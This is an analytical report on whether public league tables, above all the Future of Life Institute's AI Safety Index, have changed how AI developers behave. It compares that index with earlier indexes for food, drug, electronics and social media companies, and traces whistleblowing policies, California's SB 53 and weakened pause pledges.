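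GLAAD published its first Social Media Safety Index in 2021 and began scoring platforms in the second edition. OPB's *GLAAD gives social media giants poor grades over lack of protections* (2022) lists the original five platforms as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Twitter and YouTube. GLAAD has since added Meta's Threads. The sixth edition, GLAAD's *2026 Social Media Safety Index* (2026), uses 14 indicators to score each platform's policies and features out of 100.

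The scores rose for a while. TikTok went from 57 in 2023 to 67 in 2024, and X (formerly Twitter) went from 33 to 41, based on the scores and gains reported in Gay City News' *GLAAD report gives most social media platforms ‘F’ grade*. TikTok earned a D+ that year, and every other platform failed, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which each scored 58.

GLAAD then changed its method, so TikTok's score of 56 in 2025 does not mean that its policies had become worse, as The Boston Globe's *Major social media platforms fail to protect LGBTQ users* makes clear. The 2025 and 2026 scores are comparable, and five of the six platforms scored lower in 2026. Instagram went from 45 to 41, Facebook from 45 to 40, Threads from 40 to 39, X from 30 to 29 and YouTube from 41 to 30. TikTok stayed at 56.

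The ranks don't show much of this. TikTok's lead over second place grew from 11 points to 15, though its own score did not improve. Threads lost a point but still overtook YouTube. Meta owns three of the six platforms, so only four companies are competing, and Meta gains little when Instagram beats Facebook.

The declines followed changes in policy. In early 2025 Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct to let users call LGBTQ people mentally ill, and it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. YouTube removed gender identity from the list of characteristics that its hate speech policy protects, though a campaigner told TheWrap that the company kept insisting the policy had not changed. Both companies made these changes even though GLAAD had included them in its table for years and had given them failing grades.

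Some of the fall in scores has less to do with users' safety. GLAAD attributes part of the latest drop in YouTube's score to the company's reduced reporting on the diversity of its workforce. The *2025 Social Media Safety Index* (2025) explains that GLAAD reads only the platforms' public policies, in the English versions for the American market. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often moderators enforce the rules.

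GLAAD and two other campaign groups surveyed more than 7,000 people on Meta's platforms in 86 countries and reported that 77% felt less safe expressing themselves after the changes. The respondents were mostly women and LGBTQ people, and they compared the present with the past from memory, so the survey is better evidence of their alarm than of how much abuse increased. GLAAD's chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, wrote that she had expected low scores at first but not their "steady and precipitous erosion". Almost all the evidence in this case comes from GLAAD.

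GLAAD also describes growing political attacks on transgender people, including proposed laws in American states. A platform that strengthened its protections might please GLAAD but anger politicians. The food companies faced no comparable pressure to weaken their policies on cocoa farmers.

The platforms are especially relevant to AI because five of the six share an owner with a developer that FLI grades. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Google owns YouTube and DeepMind, and xAI bought X in 2025. These owners have years of experience with failing grades from outsiders and have learned that a company can stay in business despite them.

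### The four cases side by side

| | Behind the Brands | Access to Medicine Index | Guide to Greener Electronics | Social Media Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 20 | 15 in 2011, 17 in 2017 | 5, later 6 platforms |
| Period | 2013–2016 | 2008–2026, ten editions | 2006–2017, 19 editions | 2021–2026, six editions |
| Scores | Lowest rose from 19% to 36% | Lowest went from 1.25 to 1.29, with changes of method | Average of D+ in the last edition | Five of six fell in 2026 |
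| Change in practice | Some, but slow in supply chains | Many more plans, unclear benefit to patients | Significant at two companies | Weaker protections at Meta and YouTube |
| Other pressure | Shoppers, investors, negotiation | Funders, investors, campaigners | Environmental campaigns, European law | Politics, in the opposite direction |
| Outside evaluation | Several, at least one commissioned by Oxfam | Two favourable, one critical | Mainly the publisher's own account | Mainly the publisher's own account |

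Scores rose most clearly where the publisher ran a large public campaign alongside the table. With only four cases, that could be a coincidence. Oxfam also stopped scoring after three years, when companies may still have been making the easiest improvements. If GLAAD had stopped in 2024, its table would have looked like a modest success.

### Did rank alone ever move a company?

No company in the four cases clearly improved because of its rank alone. The drug companies come closest, since some of their managers described a low rank as a wake-up call. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, might be an example. It adopted a new access strategy in 2016 and then climbed ten places to fifth, according to Devex's *One trend in access to medicines may be cause for concern*. But the timing doesn't show why Takeda adopted the strategy, and the company had fallen to tenth by 2026.

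Unilever and Nestlé look more like rivals in a tournament. They led the table throughout, they sell to many of the same shoppers, and Unilever gained 26 points while overtaking Nestlé. This is roughly what the theory predicts for two close competitors. But both companies also faced complaints from the public and requests from investors, and Kellogg's improved even more without competing for first place.

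The effect of rank is hard to isolate because the publishers also talk to the companies they rate. Oxfam negotiated with the companies it scored, and the Access to Medicine Foundation keeps in touch with decision-makers at every company in its Index. A company that improves after such contact may be responding to its rank, to the criticism behind it, or to a useful suggestion.

Rank may matter more as evidence that people who already want a change can use to argue for it. Drug company staff told Open Consultants that the Foundation's work helped them argue internally for keeping antibiotics available. A safety researcher at an AI developer could similarly use a poor grade to show her managers that a rival already does what she has been asking for. This works only if somebody inside the company wants to make the argument and managers are willing to listen.

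### How AI development differs

The most important difference from AI is how much business a company risks losing when it improves. Kellogg's could write a better climate policy without delaying its products. A drug company would probably lose little revenue by licensing a medicine for countries where few patients could afford its usual price. AI developers can also make some improvements at little commercial risk, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. But if a developer delays a model for more safety testing, it may lose customers to a rival that does not wait. Companies did not routinely have to accept that risk to do well in any of the four tables.

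Companies don't always make improvements, even easy ones. YouTube has not restored gender identity to its policy, although this would take only two words. Enforcing the rule would take more effort. A company may also refuse an easy improvement because it disagrees with the publisher or fears a political reaction, and both could happen with AI safety.

Consumers have more power in some of the five industries than in others. A shopper who dislikes Kellogg's can buy another cereal the same day, while someone who leaves Instagram may lose touch with friends. The patients whom the Access to Medicine Foundation wants to help have little money to spend, so pressure on drug companies has to come from others. Switching between chatbots is almost as easy as switching cereals, so AI developers should be more exposed to consumer pressure than social media platforms are. But many of their customers are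 businesses that have built software around a particular model, which makes switching harder.

An AI campaign might also find it harder to recruit consumers. Hundreds of thousands of shoppers responded when Oxfam asked them to care about strangers, so people will act on harms to others. The Evidence Project reports that stories about real farmers and workers helped persuade companies. Campaigners can tell similar stories about people whom chatbots have harmed, but not about FLI's main concern, losing control of advanced AI, because that hasn't happened.

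AI developers also change much faster than these industries did. After 18 years of the Access to Medicine Index, nearly a third of late-stage medicines still have no access plan. FLI's last two editions were seven months apart, and half of the developers graded in both got a lower grade in the second.

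## Have AI developers improved since grading began?

Grades in the FLI Index fell between the last two editions, after a year in which most had risen. Of the six companies FLI has graded in all four editions, four had a higher grade in July 2026 than in December 2024. The table shows each company's place and overall grade. In the first two editions, Z.ai appeared under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

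| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, C | 1st, C+ | 1st, C+ | 1st, C+ |
| OpenAI | 3rd, D+ | 2nd, C | 2nd, C+ | 2nd, C |
| Google DeepMind | 2nd, D+ | 3rd, C- | 3rd, C | 3rd, C |
| Meta | 6th, F | 5th, D | 6th, D | 4th, D+ |
| Z.ai | 4th, D | 6th, F | 5th, D | 5th, D- |
| xAI | 5th, D- | 4th, D | 4th, D | 7th, F |
| DeepSeek | – | 7th, F | 7th, D | 8th, F |
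| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 8th, D- | 6th, D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 9th, F |

The six original companies averaged 1.25 points when the Future of Life Institute first graded them. Their average rose to 1.57 in the second edition and 1.74 in the third, then fell to 1.63 in the fourth. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are well above their first scores, while xAI and Z.ai are below theirs.

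Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta got a higher grade, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got lower ones. The letter grades don't reflect the size of these changes well. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and dropped from a C+ to a C, while Google DeepMind lost 0.07 and kept its C. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, over twice as much as any other company.

Rankings can also change easily. Only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025). Meta then gained 0.22 points and moved from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

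### How far the editions can be compared

The arrival of new companies is the easiest problem to correct. The average score of graded companies fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, but about two-fifths of that fall comes from adding Mistral, which scored lowest. Without Mistral, the July average is 1.39.

Changes in reviewers are harder to adjust for. Stuart Russell, Sneha Revanur, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj have sat on every panel, but the other members have changed each time. Robert Trager joined for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and two of the previous eight reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, did not take part.

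The marking may have become stricter. DeepSeek's grade for Governance and Accountability fell from D to F, although in both editions FLI found no public whistleblowing policy at the company and no reports of retaliation against employees. FLI could show how much changes in the panel affect grades by separately publishing the average grades from the four reviewers who have served throughout, without revealing any individual's grades.

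FLI has also changed what it asks reviewers to grade. It used 42 indicators in 2024, then 33, 35 and 37 in the next three editions. The biggest redesign came between the first two editions, when FLI turned the Transparency and Communication domain into Information Sharing. It moved lobbying, which reviewers had criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for, to another domain. It also added indicators, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. Anthropic's grade in the redesigned domain rose from D+ to A-, OpenAI's from D- to B and Google DeepMind's from D to B.

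This redesign probably accounts for much of the early improvement. Google DeepMind's score in the domain went from 1.13 to at least 3.0. Each domain supplies a sixth of the overall score, so the change was worth at least

(3.0 − 1.13) ÷ 6 = 0.31 points.

Google DeepMind's overall score rose by only 0.21, so its scores in the other five domains fell on average. By the same calculation, the redesigned domain accounted for at least two-thirds of Anthropic's rise and nearly half of OpenAI's. Some of this may be real progress, since the companies could have published more in the meantime, but the domain changed too much to tell.

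The last two editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators. The Future of Life Institute added two more in 2026, on serious incidents and military use, both in the Current Harms domain. The first edition also had an indicator on military use, but the next two did not. Comparing the 2026 domain grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) shows that these additions explain little of the decline. xAI had an F for Current Harms both times, so its lost points came from other domains. Four of the eight companies got a higher grade for Current Harms, and only Meta and DeepSeek got a lower one. DeepSeek's drop from D+ to D- accounts for roughly 0.1 of the 0.55 points it lost overall.

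The standard may also rise as models become more capable. FLI told its first panel that industry leaders and larger companies should meet a higher standard, because stronger models probably carry more risk. A company whose practices stay the same could therefore deserve a lower grade with each new model.

Even so, part of the decline in 2026 looks real. Grades for Risk Assessment fell at six of the eight companies and rose only at Meta. In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic for running the only trial with human participants to measure whether a flagship model increased the risk of bioterrorism. A year later, no company had run such a trial on the flagship model FLI assessed.

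### Did companies follow FLI's advice?

An overall grade combines so many things that it can hide developers' responses to the Index. The table therefore compares some of FLI's individual recommendations from December 2025 with what FLI and its reviewers found in July 2026.

| Company | Advice in December 2025 | Findings in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Make danger thresholds measurable | FLI repeated the advice |
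| OpenAI | Make thresholds measurable; lobby less against state safety laws | FLI repeated the first point; reviewers criticised its shifting position on state laws |
| Google DeepMind | Make thresholds measurable; clarify who acts when a model passes one | FLI repeated both points |
| Meta | Answer FLI's survey; broaden risk tests | It answered the survey and ran more tests |
| xAI | Broaden risk tests; assign responsibilities in its safety framework | Reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests and no defined decision-maker |
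| Z.ai | Publish a safety framework; improve results on safety benchmarks | No framework; better grade for Current Harms |
| Alibaba Cloud | Publish a safety framework; improve results on safety benchmarks | No framework; better benchmark results than reviewers expected |
| DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework; improve results on safety benchmarks | No framework; poor benchmark results |

Meta came closest to following its list. Reviewers also noticed that it had begun to take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously, but they dated this change to a leadership reshuffle. New managers with different views could have made the same improvements without the Index. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had a commercial reason to improve their benchmark results, because customers want models that behave reliably.

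The three leading companies mostly ignored the advice that would have limited their freedom. If a company defines a danger threshold in numbers, outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it and ask why the company has not acted, whereas a vague threshold leaves the decision to the company's executives. All three received the same advice on thresholds twice, and between the two occasions they and Meta weakened their pause pledges.

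Advice from July 2025 had similar results. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) told xAI to strengthen its draft safety framework, and xAI had published a final version by the next edition, but its grade for Safety Frameworks stayed at D+. FLI also told Zhipu AI to publish the framework it had promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and told DeepSeek to write one. Neither had done so a year later. FLI asked every company for a first concrete plan, "however imperfect", for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its reviewers found no credible plan in either of the next two editions.

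### The case of whistleblowing policies

Whistleblowing policies offer the best chance of showing that the Index caused a change, because FLI made a specific request and then checked the result twice. Such a policy explains how employees can report danger or misconduct, who will investigate, and how the company will protect them from retaliation. FLI wants companies to publish their policies because an unpublished one can contain restrictive terms that outsiders never see.

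OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, two months before the first edition of the Index, so the Index cannot have prompted it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* links the decision to a public row a few months earlier over agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators.

In July 2025, OpenAI was still the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs and "match OpenAI's transparency standard". This was a favourable test for the Index because it appealed directly to rivalry and the improvement was easy to make.

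| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy public | Full policy public | Full policy public, updated in January |
| Anthropic | Parts public | Parts public, more promised | Policy on breaches of its safety framework public |
| Google DeepMind | Parts public | Parts public, details given to FLI | Parts public, details given to FLI |
| Meta | Parts public | Parts public | Parts public, new AI procedure in preparation |
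| xAI | Details given to FLI | Details given to FLI | No public policy |

Only Anthropic did roughly what FLI had asked. It told FLI in a survey that autumn that it planned to share more publicly in the near future, according to the December version of FLI's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It published a policy later in December. But the policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Separate policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover other misconduct.

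This order of events fits the explanation that Anthropic was responding to a separate campaign just as well as the explanation that it was responding to the Index. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, launched the campaign, called Publish Your Policies, in July 2025, the same month as FLI's request. More than 35 people signed it, including former employees of AI companies. Transformer reports that AIWI also lobbied companies in private, and that one replied with a cease-and-desist letter.

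The two efforts are also connected. AIWI's campaign post, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, cites FLI's finding that most companies had no public policy, and FLI thanks AIWI for supporting its research on the quality of the policies. So the Index may have influenced Anthropic mainly by giving campaigners evidence. Anthropic already ranked first, so publishing its policy could not raise its rank, although it may have disliked trailing OpenAI on this point.

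Google DeepMind's response is easier to trace to the grading. FLI asked how it handles reports from whistleblowers, and in autumn 2025 it described how it investigates them, on what timetable, and how it protects confidentiality. It would hardly have volunteered these details. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Max Tegmark named Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of progress.

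But Google DeepMind described a policy it already had, and nothing in FLI's record suggests the company changed that policy. FLI listed the disclosure as progress in December 2025 and left the request for a public policy off Google DeepMind's next list. Google DeepMind still had not published its policy in July 2026. The company does not seem to be hiding an unusually bad policy, because FLI scored it 5.6 out of 10 for quality, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic's and 5.4 for OpenAI's.

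One of the four companies that FLI asked in July 2025 published a partial policy within a year. In December, FLI also asked Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to establish and publicise a policy, and none had done so by the next edition.

### Tegmark's claim of influence

Tegmark, who now chairs FLI, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it, although few had shown any interest at first, and took this as evidence "that they care".

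He may well know more than he can say in public, since FLI is in contact with the companies it grades. But he named no company or decision, and he has an obvious interest in presenting the Index as effective. Managers can also discuss a grade without acting on it.

The replies to the survey are weaker evidence than Tegmark suggests. Answering takes some staff time but doesn't commit a company to anything, and FLI rewards it. In 2024, FLI lowered a company's Transparency and Communication grade by one step if the company did not engage with the survey, and participation is still one of the indicators. A company that replies may care about safety, or it may just want an easy way to raise its grade.

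A company can also care about its grade without accepting it. Mistral, which came last, defended its approach instead of promising to change it. It told Axios that FLI's method penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download and modify, and argued that those customers can add the safety controls they need.

No developer appears to have publicly credited the Index, or any other safety table, with a change in its conduct. The tables may have influenced developers anyway, since a company looks better if it presents an improvement as its own idea. The drug company managers who described a low rank as a wake-up call did so in interviews with an evaluator, not in press releases. An independent evaluator could also interview AI developers' staff.

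### Laws that require similar changes

During the same period, governments began to require some of what FLI had been asking for. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they deal with catastrophic risks. It also protects employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation.

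The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) quotes the code's section on risk culture, which gives publishing a whistleblowing policy on the company's website as one example of good practice.

The law is the more convincing explanation for Meta's plans. Meta told FLI in 2026 that it was preparing a procedure for employees to report catastrophic risks that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, a phrase that also appears in SB 53. FLI had been asking Meta for better whistleblower protections since 2025, but Meta seems to have drafted the procedure with the law in mind.

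OpenAI's behaviour suggests the same. FLI had not asked it to change its whistleblowing policy, yet OpenAI updated the policy on 12 January 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect. The timing could be a coincidence, but the Index doesn't explain the update any better.

Anthropic's case is less clear. It publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and published its whistleblowing policy about two weeks before the law took effect. But the whistleblowing clauses FLI cites require a reporting channel, not a public policy. The policy also doesn't look like a simple summary of the company's legal duties. FLI gave it zero points on whether it promises employees timely feedback, although the law requires monthly updates. FLI gives zero when it finds no information, so Anthropic may promise these updates in a document it hasn't published. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that Anthropic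 seemed to have chosen openness without direct pressure from regulators.

The approaching legal deadlines that FLI mentions also help explain why more companies have published safety frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had one when the first edition came out, and Meta and xAI have since published theirs. Anthropic now lists a "Frontier Compliance Framework" beside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the name suggests Anthropic wrote it with legal requirements in mind. All six companies in the first edition had also promised in Seoul in 2024 to write a framework, several months before FLI first graded them.

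Since 2026, FLI's grading sheets have listed the relevant parts of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as background for reviewers. This makes it even harder to tell whether a company whose grade improved was responding to the Index or to the law.

### How to separate the table's effect from the law's

The details of companies' policies could help, because FLI and California do not ask for exactly the same things.

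| Feature of a whistleblowing policy | What FLI rewards | What SB 53 requires | What adoption would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous internal reports | Yes | Yes | Either could be the reason |
| Progress updates for the employee | Within three months | Every month | Monthly updates point to the law |
| Checks for retaliation after a case ends | For at least 12 months | Not in the clauses FLI cites | The law is not the reason |
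| Publication of the policy | Yes | Not in the clauses FLI cites | The law is not the main reason |

So far, this comparison offers little evidence that the Index has changed what companies do. In 2026 all nine companies scored zero for checking for retaliation after a case ends, and only two had a public policy. FLI's standards also draw on European law and international guidelines, so a company that met the standards might be following those laws and guidelines rather than responding to the Index. And the retaliation check is only one of 29 items within a single indicator, so adopting it would barely raise a company's overall grade.

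Another approach is to look for companies that FLI grades but SB 53 does not cover, or the reverse. The three Chinese developers are a rough example of the first group, since Californian law has less power over them. None of them published a whistleblowing policy after FLI requested it in December 2025. This may mean that the Index has little effect without a law behind it, but the companies had only six months to respond before FLI stopped collecting evidence, and Chinese companies tend to look to their own government for rules. If any developers that SB 53 covers but FLI does not grade adopted the same practices at the same time as the graded companies, the law would be the more likely cause.

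A change in the law would also help show why companies keep their new reporting channels. Transformer reported in late 2025 that the Trump administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI. If the federal government overrode SB 53 and companies then dropped the channels, it would probably mean the law had kept them in place. If companies kept the channels, reputation would be a more plausible reason, although a company may also keep a system because it has already paid for it.

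Knowing when the companies began work internally would narrow down the possible causes further. If Anthropic began drafting its public policy before July 2025, neither FLI's request nor AIWI's campaign can have prompted it. If it began in August, that would suggest one of them did, and if it began in October, the policy could also be a response to the new law.

FLI could learn the most by running an experiment. Suppose it found four inexpensive gaps at each of nine companies, or 36 in all, and chose 18 at random to name in its public recommendations. The law would affect both halves alike. If naming a gap made no difference, and companies closed eight of the 36, the chance that at least seven of those eight would be among the 18 named gaps is

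[C(18,7) × C(18,1) + C(18,8)] ÷ C(36,8) ≈ 0.02,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A result that lopsided would therefore be good evidence that the recommendations work, even with only nine companies. It would not be perfect, because a company that decides to improve may close several gaps at once, and because companies can find the unnamed gaps by reading FLI's list of indicators. FLI would also have to hold back some useful advice until the next edition.

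## What happens when a leading developer ignores its grade?

The easiest sign to check is whether a developer answers FLI's survey. The table below shows which developers answered in each edition. Its last column shows which ones wrote a report for another league table, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, in December 2025.

| Company | FLI, Dec 2024 | FLI, July 2025 | FLI, Dec 2025 | FLI, July 2026 | Stanford, Dec 2025 |
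|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not rated |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public material only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Public material only | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Public material only | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No | No |
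| Mistral | – | – | – | No | No |

Participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey grew from two of six companies to three of seven, then five of eight and five of nine. In the first edition, only xAI and Z.ai gave substantive answers, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published. OpenAI joined xAI and Z.ai in the second edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The survey shrank from 85 questions in 2024 to 35 in 2026, which may explain part of the growth in participation.

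Cumming (2025), announcing the third edition for FLI, wrote that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". That is true only in that five had never taken part at once. xAI and Z.ai had answered both earlier surveys and OpenAI had answered one, so only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new.

A company that doesn't answer may still care about safety. Anthropic ranked first in two editions without answering. The penalty for not answering is also small, about 0.05 points overall in 2024.

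A company can also ignore one table while cooperating with another. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Meta among seven companies that submitted their own reports, in the same month that FLI recorded no answer from it. Anthropic answered FLI but did not submit a report to Stanford, so Stanford's researchers had to write one for it, as they did for Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have never answered FLI either, so they are the most likely to be indifferent to tables in general.

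xAI is harder to read because it answered three times and then stopped. Neither FLI nor Axios reports an explanation from the company. Its silence probably lowered its grades too. In the third edition xAI had told FLI privately how it handles whistleblowers, and it got a D for Governance and Accountability. In the fourth it told FLI nothing and got an F. Some of xAI's fall may therefore reflect what it stopped disclosing, not what it stopped doing.

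### No audience that cares

A company has little reason to improve its grade if nobody it depends on reads the table. For DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the most important audience is the Chinese government. According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese regulators can fine a provider up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service or remove its app from stores. Even voluntary technical standards influence companies, because regulators refer to them when judging whether a company has obeyed the law.

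DeepSeek may not be free to answer. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company "not to engage with the media without approval". DeepSeek's staff do discuss AI's dangers within China, where one of its researchers, Chen Deli, warned a state-backed conference that AI could disrupt society by taking over people's work. In December 2025, FLI credited DeepSeek with helping to set standards for the most serious risks, and Alibaba Cloud with contributing to China's binding watermarking rules.

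But Z.ai operates under the same government and has answered every survey, so being Chinese doesn't by itself explain a company's silence. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, is also the only head of a graded company to have signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Yet Z.ai still hasn't published a safety framework, so answering the survey doesn't guarantee improvement.

### Rejecting the standard

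Mistral did not answer FLI's survey, but it cared enough about its grade to dispute it in replies to journalists. It objected that FLI penalises open-weight models. It also told Axios that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a danger, and that open models are a check on this.

Mistral is right that FLI's approach counts against open weights. One of the nine indicators for Current Harms is whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. In 2024 FLI's reviewers criticised Meta for releasing its weights, because malicious users could strip out the safeguards. Mistral expects businesses to add their own controls, which they may do, but criminals won't. FLI also lists concentration of power among the harms that its benchmarks do not measure, so a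 company gets little credit for reducing this danger.

However, the objection cannot explain most of Mistral's grade. If its F for Current Harms had been a C, its overall score would have risen by at most 2.0 ÷ 6 = 0.33, from 0.33 to 0.66. That is still an F, about level with xAI. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for Current Harms. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which require a published safety framework, but has not published one. It could write a framework or a whistleblowing policy and still keep its models open-weight.

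Mistral also disagrees with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about which dangers are real. FLI quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calling warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics". He thinks some large companies exaggerate the danger to win regulations that would shut out smaller rivals. An F for Existential Safety is therefore unlikely to embarrass him, and it might even please customers who agree with him.

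Such views can change when a company's leaders change. Meta's former head of global affairs compared the alarm over AI to a "moral panic". Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, warned before joining that superintelligence could help people make biological weapons. Under him, Meta answered FLI's survey for the first time.

### Improvements that cost too much

Cost plausibly explains some of what xAI has not done. FLI's first recommendation to it in 2026 was to build a substantial safety team, which would be expensive. But answering a fourth survey would have taken little work, so cost alone doesn't explain why xAI didn't respond.

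xAI doesn't seem to reject FLI's basic concern either. Its founder, Elon Musk, told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all". The company's own documents are more relaxed. Its safety framework argues that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", which leaves it free to go ahead after a bad test result. It has also promised to supply the military with AI "without ideological constraints". A company seeking such customers may see little benefit in a better grade from FLI. It is also possible that the employees who used to answer the survey have left, since FLI found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

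These explanations lead to different predictions. If xAI has no audience for its grade, it should start to respond when large customers or regulators ask about it. If it rejects the standard, it should still improve in the areas where it agrees with FLI. If cost is the obstacle, it should at least make the cheap improvements. Publishing a whistleblowing policy would be cheap, and xAI hasn't done it so far, which counts against cost as the main explanation.

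### How safety frameworks spread

One company that ignores its grade may not stop the others from improving. The spread of safety frameworks suggests that developers don't always wait for all their competitors to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example, then sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to write a framework, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

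Supporters call this a race to the top, which is what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it wants the Index to drive. At least eight of the twenty companies that promised governments a framework had still not published one by then, and their failure did not stop the other twelve. But the frameworks are weak evidence for league tables. Seven of the twelve came from companies that FLI has never graded: Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Imitation and the promise to governments can explain those seven without the Index.

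Each company that published a framework was also free to decide how demanding to make it, though the law has since limited that freedom. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers the four dangers named in the European Union's code of practice: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also defines a catastrophe in nearly the same terms as California's SB 53, as more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars of damage. The company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which began the supposed race to the top, leaves out cyberattacks and manipulation, so it covers fewer dangers than the framework written with the law in mind.

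### How the pause pledges weakened

The most demanding part of the early frameworks was the promise to stop, which four of the five American developers have since weakened. The table gives the wording as the Future of Life Institute quotes or describes it.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind (2023) | Will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (February 2026) |
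| OpenAI | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold further deployment or development" (version 1.0) | A response "may involve" a hold (version 2.0), then no commitment (versions 3.0 and 3.1) |
| Meta | "Stop" at the most serious danger threshold and "Do not release" at the one below | "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" (April 2026) |

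Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what several developers do. It argued that imposing strict safeguards on itself whatever its rivals did could be counterproductive, because less careful companies might take the lead while it held back. Its new policy lets it consider how its risks compare with its competitors'. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

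OpenAI's conditions for using its exception require it to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and make sure the overall risk of severe harm does not rise. It still says it would "halt further development" of a model at its highest danger level until it had specified adequate safeguards. FLI reports no reasons from Google DeepMind or Meta, and the passages it quotes from their frameworks do not mention competitors.

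FLI's reviewers placed much of the blame on Anthropic, and one wrote that its retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates support this only in part. Meta changed its framework soon after Anthropic did, so it may have been following Anthropic's example. But OpenAI had added its clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic's retreat. The leaders could learn from one another to make exceptions, without an example from any company at the bottom of FLI's table.

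### What the retreat cost in grades

A league table can hold a company to a promise only if breaking the promise lowers the company's grade. The Safety Frameworks grade should have reflected the change, since the reviewers criticised it in that domain.

| Company | Safety Frameworks, Dec 2025 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
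| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic and Meta both weakened their pledges between these two editions, and both got a higher grade. The same documents also included improvements, with Anthropic promising a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures and Meta adding loss of control to the dangers it covers. The reviewers may have marked both companies down for the weaker pledges but given them more credit for the improvements. Either way, an executive who looked only at the grade would have concluded that the new framework was a success.

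A harsher penalty would not necessarily have changed the ranking. Losing a full letter in this domain would have lowered Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.49, still well ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. A zero would have lowered its score by at least 0.45 points and put it just behind OpenAI, but no reviewer would give a zero to the most detailed framework in the table.

### When one holdout matters

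A developer benefits from some improvements whatever its rivals do, but from others only if rivals make them too. Suppose a better reputation is worth 3 units to a developer, and a whistleblowing policy takes away 1 unit whatever rivals do. The developer then gains 2 units by publishing a policy, even if every rival refuses to.

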